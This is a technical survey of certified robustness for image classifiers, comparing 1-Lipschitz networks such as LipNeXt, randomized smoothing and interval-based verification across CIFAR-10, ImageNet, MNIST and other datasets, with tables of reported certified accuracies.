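Every standard network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. But this bound is usually far too high. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the bound would be about a million, and the certified radius would be too small to be useful.

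### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

The usual solution is to build the network entirely from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying by a weight matrix stretches lengths by at most the matrix's largest singular value. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, have all their singular values equal to 1, so they preserve every length. For a chain of them, the product of the layers' constants therefore equals the true constant of the chain.

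Ordinary gradient descent would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Some early methods added a penalty for this to the loss, but a penalty only keeps the matrix close to orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee the layer's Lipschitz constant. Most later methods compute the weights from free parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the free parameter could be an angle t, and the layer would use the matrix that rotates by t. The layer then stays 1-Lipschitz whatever value t takes during training. A third approach changes the optimiser so that the matrix stays orthogonal after each training step.

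ReLU is also 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative inputs to zero. Many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which outputs the larger value in each pair of neurons followed by the smaller, and so preserves the vector's length. Attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant because of the products they compute. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

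Training also has to produce large margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins can certify robustness only to tiny perturbations. A common loss subtracts about √2·ε from the true class's score, which trains the network to score the true class above every other class by at least that much.

### Seven layer types with the same training time

Papers on new layers tend to use different network sizes and training times. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2023) kept the architecture, loss and optimiser fixed and trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They tested seven layer types in four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million weights for most types. They chose the settings using a tenth of the training images, which avoids the tuning on test images that affects the interval-training benchmarks. One of their datasets, CIFAR-100,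 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for SOC, which builds its convolutions from a matrix exponential, and for CPL, which subtracts a correction from its input.

| Dataset and layer | 1.5M weights | 6M | 25M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SOC | 61.3% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CPL | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SOC | 30.6% | 32.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
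| CIFAR-100, CPL | 30.1% | not reported | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| TinyImageNet, SOC | 18.9% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| TinyImageNet, CPL | 18.9% | 19.7% | 20.3% | 20.1% |

Six of the seven layer types have results at both of the two largest sizes, which gives 18 comparisons. The second-largest network beats the largest in 14 of them. The larger networks were trained on each image far fewer times, so these results aren't evidence that more capacity hurts. In two hours on CIFAR-10, SOC makes 201 passes through the training set at 25 million weights and 77 at 100 million.

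The choice of layer mattered about as much as network size. On CIFAR-10, the SOC network with 25 million weights beats the equally large AOL network, whose layers are only almost orthogonal, by 5.3 points. Making the SOC network 16 times larger gained 5.0 points. Layer choice mattered even more on TinyImageNet, where *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 24.7% for its Sandwich layers with 39 million weights, more than an SLL network reaches with 1.1 billion. Prach and colleagues left Sandwich layers out of their main comparison because the gradients almost vanished near the input in their setup.

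### Scaling to two billion weights

As recently as 2023, adding capacity to these networks was hard. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that a larger network helps only if its Lipschitz bound stays tight and easy to compute. Kai Hu, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues have since scaled up such networks with LiResNet in 2023, an improved version in 2024 and LipNeXt in 2026.

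Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed the convolutions, which are expensive to keep orthogonal. They proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves all lengths only if it does nothing more than shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. Their network therefore uses shifts. Each block does the following:

1. Add a learned position signal and mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
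2. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split between the four directions.
3. Undo the first mixing and mix again with a second orthogonal matrix.
4. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

Training keeps the matrices orthogonal by updating them with a matrix exponential. Large networks need small steps, for which a few terms of a series approximate the exponential well. With this approximation and 16-bit arithmetic, Hu and colleagues trained a network with one billion weights at 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch. BRONet, a 2025 network from another team, took 10.5 minutes per epoch with 86 million weights.

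The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, both in per cent, for networks trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues took many of the figures for the older networks from earlier papers.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M (ImageNet), 83M (others) | 81.0 / 69.8 | 53.0 / 40.2 | 40.9 / 26.2 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
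| BRONet | 68M to 86M | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 / 71.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 | 42.5 / 32.0 | |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | |
| LipNeXt | 1B | | | | 55.9 / 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | | | | 57.0 / 41.2 |

Quadrupling LipNeXt's weights raised certified accuracy by 2.0 to 3.0 points on the three smaller datasets. But on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, the larger network reaches only 43.3%, compared with 45.9% for the smaller one. Both trail a 2022 network with AOL layers, which reaches 49.0% despite a natural accuracy of only 71.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting on a small dataset and fix it with generated training images.

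Experiments on ImageNet isolate the effect of size better. On 400 of its classes, at ε = 1, doubling the number of weights four times, from 64 million to one billion, while keeping the depth at 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The successive gains were 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helped less. Going from 32 to 128 blocks at a fixed width quadrupled the number of weights but added 0.6 points.

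On all 1,000 classes at ε = 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 21.1% with one billion weights and 22.4% with two billion. The paper's headline gain of 8 points is over LiResNet's 14.2%, but that network is about 40 times smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new design from the effect of size. Against BRONet, which is similar in size, LipNeXt with 64 million weights leads by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on TinyImageNet. Le and Cao list both the LipNeXt and BRONet papers among those that give no confidence intervals, so the two smaller leads could be due to variation between random seeds.

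### When the Lipschitz constant is wrong

All these certificates divide by L, so an L that is too low makes every radius too large. If the program uses an L of 1 when the true value is 1.1, an image with a margin of 1 gets a radius of 0.71 instead of 0.64. Small errors compound across layers, so 100 layers that each stretch lengths by 0.1% could together stretch them by 10.5%.

Some published code has had this problem. Prach and colleagues found that the original implementation of ECO, another orthogonal convolution, didn't produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their architecture, so they dropped it. The power method, which is widely used to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check of the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. The check exposed flaws that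 allowed a demonstration network to count as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

They raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, because its low-precision training makes the Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. But Hu and colleagues reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch, which should keep the error small.

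### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing puts no restrictions on the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies many such copies and returns the most common answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it is the base network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the standard ℓ2 guarantee in 2019. If the top class has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up pB, then

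certified radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the normal bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that the formula is a Lipschitz certificate. For any base network, moving the input by δ changes Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability by at most δ/σ. The top class's value can fall by δ/σ while the runner-up's rises by δ/σ, so the two can't meet until 2δ/σ reaches the original gap between them.

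If the decision boundary is flat and 0.64 away from the input, noise with σ = 0.5 crosses it 10% of the time, as in the example above. By the theorem, no base network with those two probabilities can give the smoothed classifier a closer boundary.

Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, which keeps pA low. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) recounts. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found an easier method, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) and passes the result to an existing classifier.

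### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. The formula then uses a lower confidence bound for pA and an upper one for pB (*Position*, 2025). With the common setting α = 0.001, the chance that the sampling produces a false certificate for an image is at most 0.1%.

That probability concerns only the random noise samples. If the bounds on pA and pB are right, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Someone who certifies 10,000 images should still expect up to about ten false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider this rate too high for security-critical uses.

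The guarantee covers only the vote, not the base network, which may change its answer after a tiny perturbation. A user therefore has to deploy the whole vote to benefit, and the result of each vote is again estimated from a finite sample.

The number of sampled copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound for pA is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.9993. With pB at most 1 − pA, the radius is 3.2σ, which is the largest any image can get, however robust the classifier is. Raising the limit to 4σ would take about 218,000 copies.

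### Smoothing results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) ran Carlini and colleagues' method with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, and the radius-0 column is the smoothed classifier's natural accuracy.

| Dataset and noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
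| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit on the certified radius, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5, so they don't show that the classifier is fragile at larger radii. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

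Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by choosing the noise level σ separately for each image. They prove that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, and they use a second smoothed network to pick σ and certify that it is constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. At a radius of 0.5, this method reached a certified accuracy of 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on ImageNet, compared with 39.2% and 55.8% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise.

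A fixed σ often does better, though. On ImageNet, the adaptive method scores 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and a fixed σ = 0.5 beats it at all three. At radius 2.0, it scores 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for σ = 1.0. The adaptive method's advantage is that one classifier covers the whole range of radii, but this doesn't help a user who needs only one particular radius. All the ImageNet figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test on 500 images and a sampling error of up to about four points either way.

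Computing the votes is slow. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 14 seconds on a single graphics card, so the full test set would take 39 hours, and the adaptive method took 60% longer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Its method calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network, so the guarantee also has to account for the approximation's error.

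At ε = 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies 52.4% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. Much of this gap comes from the difference in natural accuracy, which is 74.4% for the smoothed classifier and 41.0% for the LipNeXt network trained for that radius. The denoiser and classifier used for smoothing have about 860 million weights together, fewer than LipNeXt's two billion, so size doesn't explain the gap. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the two methods are much closer. Smoothing certifies 28.6% of images, and a large SLL network listed by Prach and colleagues certifies 27.3%.

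### Comparison with ℓ∞ verification

A certificate in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm implies a weaker one in the other. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 1.95/255, so the AOL network's 49.0% is also a certified accuracy at that ℓ∞ radius. MTL-IBP reached 64.4% at the slightly larger 2/255, so interval-based training is well ahead under ℓ∞, the norm it trains for. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ proof at 2/255 covers only an ℓ2 radius of 2/255, because the whole perturbation could fall on a single pixel value. That is far below the AOL network's ℓ2 radius of 108/255.

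Increasing network size helps more with Lipschitz networks than with interval training. Making CNN-7 at least twice as wide gained 0.36 points on average, while doubling LipNeXt's width gained 2.0 to 3.0 points at 36/255. This is probably because interval bounds get looser as layers get wider, whereas a wide orthogonal layer still has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) adds that fitting the training data generally seems to be harder for these networks than generalising, and extra capacity should help with fitting. The smoothing results don't separate the effect of network size from that of the dataset, because Sun and colleagues used much larger networks on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

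The datasets do not always rank in the same order. At a radius of 36/255, Lipschitz networks have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by CIFAR-100, but BRONet scores higher on ImageNet (37.6%) than on TinyImageNet (29.0%), even though ImageNet has five times as many classes. With smoothing, certified accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at every radius from 0.5 to 2.0.

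Image size probably explains much of this. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture shrinks it to 32 × 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Averaging 49 independent values divides the noise by 7, so σ = 0.5 becomes 0.07, and it also divides the length of any perturbation by at least 7. A radius of 1 on ImageNet is then comparable to 1/7, or about 36/255, on CIFAR-10. At these radii, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet and 73.2% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is again the easier dataset for smoothing, with at least 57.0% compared with 52.4% on ImageNet. The 57.0% was measured at a radius of 0.5, and certified accuracy at 1/7 can't be lower.

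## Comparisons across datasets and experiments that change the data

The order of the datasets in the Lipschitz and smoothing results depended partly on the radius and the image size, and the same is true of scores in the ℓ∞ norm. Mao and colleagues make the comparison easier because they used the CNN-7 architecture on all three of their datasets and tuned every training method. The table gives the best certified accuracy in each setting divided by the natural accuracy of a standard-trained CNN-7, to roughly account for how hard the images are to classify. The last column does the same with the best adversarial accuracy of any network in the benchmark.

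| Dataset and ε | Standard training, natural | Best certified | Certified ÷ standard | Adversarial ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.52% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 93.95% | 94% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 64.41% | 71% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 35.41% | 39% | 47% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 27.73% | 58% | 69% |

Unsolved queries lower certified accuracy but not adversarial accuracy. The five settings rank in the same order on both ratios, so time-outs probably don't explain the pattern.

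It's less clear how much of the pattern comes from the images themselves. From the top row to the bottom, ε falls from about 25 grey levels to one, and the number of input values rises from 784 to 12,288. The number of classes rises from 10 to 200, and the number of training images per class falls from about 6,000 to 500. The task is also much harder for this architecture, since even with standard training it classifies fewer than half of the TinyImageNet test images correctly.

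The radius alone can change the certified ratio a lot. On CIFAR-10, with the same images and architecture, increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the certified ratio from 71% to 39%. This drop is larger than the one from MNIST at 0.1 to CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

A proof at one radius also covers every smaller one, so some comparisons at equal ε need no new experiments. The 98.52% on MNIST at 0.1 is a lower bound for the same network at 8/255 (about 0.03), where the best CIFAR-10 network reaches 35.41%. At 1/255, CIFAR-10 has a ratio of at least 71%, compared with 58% for TinyImageNet, or 64% with the better-tuned network of Kaulen and colleagues. Verified robustness at the same radius is therefore higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and higher on CIFAR-10 than on TinyImageNet, but these comparisons don't control for the other differences between the datasets.

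### Handwritten digits and Mars frost

The second experiment by Le and Cao removes some of those differences. They converted photographs of Mars's surface to MNIST's 28 × 28 greyscale format and trained the same four-layer residual network to decide whether each image shows frost. As on MNIST, they used ten seeds and tried to verify 100 test images per network, with five minutes per query.

| ε on Mars frost | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |
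|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean certified share | 77.3% | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 39.1% |

By interpolation, the certified share falls to one half at a radius of about 0.0008 on Mars and 0.0071 on MNIST, which is nine times as large. Neither the architecture nor the number of input values, which is 784 in both cases, can explain this difference. The number of classes should make Mars easier to certify, since a proof has to rule out only one wrong answer there, compared with nine on MNIST.

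The difference in accuracy is a more plausible cause, though misclassified inputs alone can't explain much of the gap. Le and Cao stopped training at a test accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on Mars, and inputs that a network misclassifies tend to lie close to its decision boundary. But if 16 of the 100 Mars images were misclassified and never certified, the certified share of the other 84 would still fall to one half at about 0.0009, and the gap would shrink only from ninefold to about eightfold.

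Low accuracy may still be a sign of something that also affects the correctly classified images. If frost and bare ground differ only faintly, a network has to react strongly to small changes in brightness to tell them apart, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

Le and Cao also used different training parameters for Mars, and their stopping rule could have made training much longer or shorter. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

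The units are also uncertain, because Le and Cao normalised the pixel values and their ε could refer to the values before or after that step. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation of the pixel values, which is about 0.31 for MNIST and can't exceed 0.5 for any dataset with values from 0 to 1. If ε refers to the normalised values, the true gap is at least fivefold, and more than ninefold if the Mars images have less contrast than MNIST digits.

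Unsolved queries could make the measured gap too large or too small. The critical ε values of other MNIST networks suggest that many of the MNIST failures are time-outs. If so, and if the Mars failures are mostly real, the difference in robustness is more than ninefold.

The certified share also falls much more gradually on Mars. On MNIST it drops from 81.6% to 22.3% when ε grows by a third, while on Mars it drops from 77.3% to 39.1% when ε triples. Fitting a log-normal curve to each set of averages gives a spread of about 17% around the median on MNIST and a factor of nearly three on Mars. The shallower curve would explain why the Mars results varied less between seeds.

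Le and Cao also found that a seed with a high certified share on one half of the Mars images often did less well on the other half. The correlation between the halves was as low as 0.31, compared with at least 0.966 on MNIST. They conclude that a seed's advantage may not carry over to new data. But most of the standard deviations between Mars seeds are about six points, or three images out of 50, so chance differences between the two halves could easily hide a real advantage.

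### Enlarging the images

The Mars comparison keeps the number of pixels fixed and changes the images. Other researchers did the reverse to test the common belief that images with more pixels are easier to attack.

The belief has some theory behind it. Take a single neuron that adds up d pixel values with random weights. Networks usually start training with weights of about 1/√d, so that the sum doesn't grow with the size of the image. An attacker who can change every value by ε will raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. Together these changes shift the sum by about

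d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore doubles the damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the damage grows at the same rate in a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training.

To test whether the predicted growth of adversarial vulnerability with √d, where d is the input dimension, persists after training, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size and attacked them with PGD at an ε of 0.0008. After standard training, vulnerability grew with √d as predicted, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at about the same point.

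Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did a similar experiment with MNIST digits at 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 pixels. They too used PGD attacks, and they measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. Standard-trained networks were far more vulnerable on the larger digits. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the network doubled each time the image width doubled.

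That doubling is expected if enlargement makes no real difference. Copying a pixel into a 2 × 2 block turns one change of size δ into four, with a combined ℓ2 length of √(4δ²) = 2δ. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible robustness scales in exactly this way. One half of the result follows from the block averaging that made the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 radii comparable. A classifier for small digits also works on large digits if it first averages each 2 × 2 block, and it then tolerates ℓ2 changes at least twice as long.

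The same construction works in the ℓ∞ norm without rescaling, because the average of four changes of at most ε is itself at most ε. IBP also gives the same bounds for the rest of the network as it did on the small image, because if four copies of a pixel value x each lie in [x − ε, x + ε], interval arithmetic puts their average in the same interval. An enlarged dataset therefore permits at least the same certified accuracy as the original, although standard training doesn't find the networks that achieve it.

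Even the √d growth of standard-trained networks is too weak to explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values, so this growth would only halve the tolerated ε. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, certified accuracy is 94% on MNIST at a radius 38 times larger than the one at which it is 64% on CIFAR-10.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST and CIFAR-10 at nearly the same input size. A 56 × 56 MNIST digit has 3,136 input values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier was still much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, which shows that dimension isn't the main cause of the difference. They attribute it to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. This is plausible, but the images also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects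 from that of complexity.

A real high-resolution photograph contains detail that copying pixels cannot add. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of this detail with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, sorted into 12 classes. PGD training gave much better trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on shrunken ones. More pixels can therefore help a network trained for robustness.

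### The distance between classes

If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and no classifier can be right everywhere in both. A dataset with many such pairs would limit certified accuracy for every network. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked four datasets for such pairs by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour in another class, without training a network or altering any images.

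They also ran adversarial training on each dataset and measured accuracy under a PGD attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ ε | Adversarial accuracy, training images | Adversarial accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 | 99.95% | 98.03% |
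| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 | 79.91% | 54.17% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 90.48% | 82.25% |

The SVHN distance leaves out three problem images, including duplicates with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images. Without these images, every distance is above 2ε. The MNIST distance is above 0.6, so the balls around its training images don't overlap even at the larger radius of 0.3.

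Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest one. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still answers "cat".

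The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image in each class. If it has only the training images, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gets most CIFAR-10 test images wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separated samples don't guarantee separated classes. Their result means that overlapping balls don't limit scores on these datasets, but it doesn't provide a usable robust network.

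The smallest distance between images of different classes also doesn't predict which dataset is harder. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have almost the same distance relative to ε, yet adversarial test accuracy is 98% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. At the same ε, SVHN has a smaller distance than CIFAR-10 but a higher adversarial accuracy. One reason is that this distance depends on a single pair of images. The ℓ∞ norm also counts only the pixel that differs most, so a "1" and the same "1" shifted slightly to the side can be almost as far apart as a "1" and an "8".

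The difference between the last two columns is a better clue. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the network resist the attack on 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. On MNIST the two shares are almost equal, which fits Bosman and colleagues' finding that critical ε differs little between training and test images. The CIFAR-10 network's robustness around its training images mostly does not carry over to test images.

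Yang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, dropout raised adversarial test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.12% to 63.24% on SVHN. It made almost no difference with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. These scores come from a ten-step PGD attack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

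### More training images

A network that is robust around its training images but not around new ones may need more training images. Prach and Lampert (2024) conclude in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. They also found faint patterns in the data that help ordinary classifiers but not robust ones.

Such a pattern increases the amount of data a robust network needs. Suppose, for example, that certain pixels are brighter by 0.01 in images of cats and darker by 0.01 in images of dogs. A standard network can learn this rule from a few examples. At ε = 0.03, an attacker can reverse the difference, so a robust network has to use larger features instead, such as ear shape, which vary more and take more examples to learn.

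According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. If that means percentage points, ten times as many images would add about 17 points.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues added generated ones in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). Another team had made these with a diffusion model trained on the original 50,000. In every epoch, 30% of the training images were real and 70% were generated. The networks have built-in Lipschitz-type guarantees, so the scores below measure proven robustness rather than robustness to particular attacks. The first three rows are for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and the last two are for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255.

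| Network on CIFAR-10 | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet with dropout | 39.72% | 41.23% | 40.35% | 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| LOT, large | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet, large | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |

The first million images improved every network by 1.5 to 5.3 points. SortNet's gain without dropout looks large partly because removing dropout hurt the version trained only on real images. The gain is about two points over the best SortNet trained only on real images.

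Increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million added almost nothing to these networks' certified accuracy, although Brau and colleagues write that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to 8% in some cases. Too little training doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for LOT, which trains on about 35,000 generated images in each of its 600 epochs, or 21 million in all, enough to go through the largest set twice.

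The gain from the first million generated images is also far below what the rule for real data predicts. Going from 50,000 to about a million images is more than four doublings, so the predicted gain is over 20 points. The shortfall isn't surprising, because a diffusion model trained on 50,000 images can't supply much information that wasn't already in them.

Generated images may help for a different reason. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that they are easier to classify on average, so less of the training goes toward hard images and more toward making the network's decision boundary robust. In that study, training on generated images alone lowered performance. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) found that even unrealistic images sampled at random could improve robustness in adversarial training, so at least some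 of the benefit doesn't require the new images to be good substitutes for real ones.

The extra images did help the networks benefit more from longer training. Training the large LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 changed its certified accuracy from 64.53% to 64.39% with real images alone, but raised it from 67.47% to 69.05% with five million generated images added. Altstidl and colleagues also report that the gap between a network's training and test accuracy predicts well how much generated data will help it. This is consistent with the large gaps Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

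On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy rose by 8.1 points, from 9.20% to 17.28%, but this was again the version without dropout, and the starting score may have been too low. The other three networks gained between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

Attack-based results suggest that, at practical scales, adding generated data will eventually stop improving robustness. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network that was adversarially trained with 300 million generated images and reached 74% adversarial accuracy. The scaling law fitted to such networks levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

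### Whether ε means the same on every dataset

A change of size ε can be more serious on one dataset than on another, so comparing datasets at a single ε can mislead. For example, if every image in a dataset has its contrast halved, the pixel values run from 0 to 0.5. A network that doubles its input and then classifies as before makes the same decisions, but every critical ε is half as large. Its certified accuracy at a fixed ε is therefore lower, even though the task hasn't changed.

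Dividing ε by the standard deviation of the pixel values would correct for differences in their spread, but it makes little difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the standard deviations are about 0.31 and 0.25. MNIST's more important advantage is that most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which makes a radius of 0.3 much less demanding than its size suggests. At that radius, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a network that thresholds each pixel at 0.5 removes the whole perturbation, except at the grey edges of the strokes. Thresholding would destroy most of what colour photographs show, because they use the full range of values.

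A large enough ball can also contain images that belong to another class, and a counterexample of that kind doesn't reveal a mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), tested how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at ε = 0.03 and 0.05 and on three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03, and passed each counterexample to a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if about 30% of the panel agreed with the network's new answer.

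Across all six networks, the paper's counts give 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 among 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%). The paper states rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, which match only the first test on each dataset.

The panel was a poor substitute for human inspection. Afzal and colleagues checked those first tests by eye, and their corrections imply 79 false positives out of 695 on MNIST (11%) and 35 out of 615 on CIFAR-10 (6%). The panel had identified fewer than half of the false positives on MNIST and fewer than a quarter of those on CIFAR-10.

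A change of 8 to 13 grey levels rarely turns one digit into another, so most of these cases probably involve images that were already ambiguous. One example is a digit labelled 2 that also looks like a 1.

To allow for ambiguous images, Afzal and colleagues changed the query so that the network could give any answer the panel accepted for the original image. Across the six MNIST tests, the number of proofs rose from 1,572 to 1,682. The second round also included slightly more images, so the verified share rose only from 28.5% to 29.7%. Ambiguous images therefore lower the MNIST scores slightly at these radii. They can't explain why CIFAR-10 scores are so much lower, because false positives were less common there. Afzal and colleagues didn't test MNIST at 0.1 or 0.3, where more counterexamples might be ambiguous.

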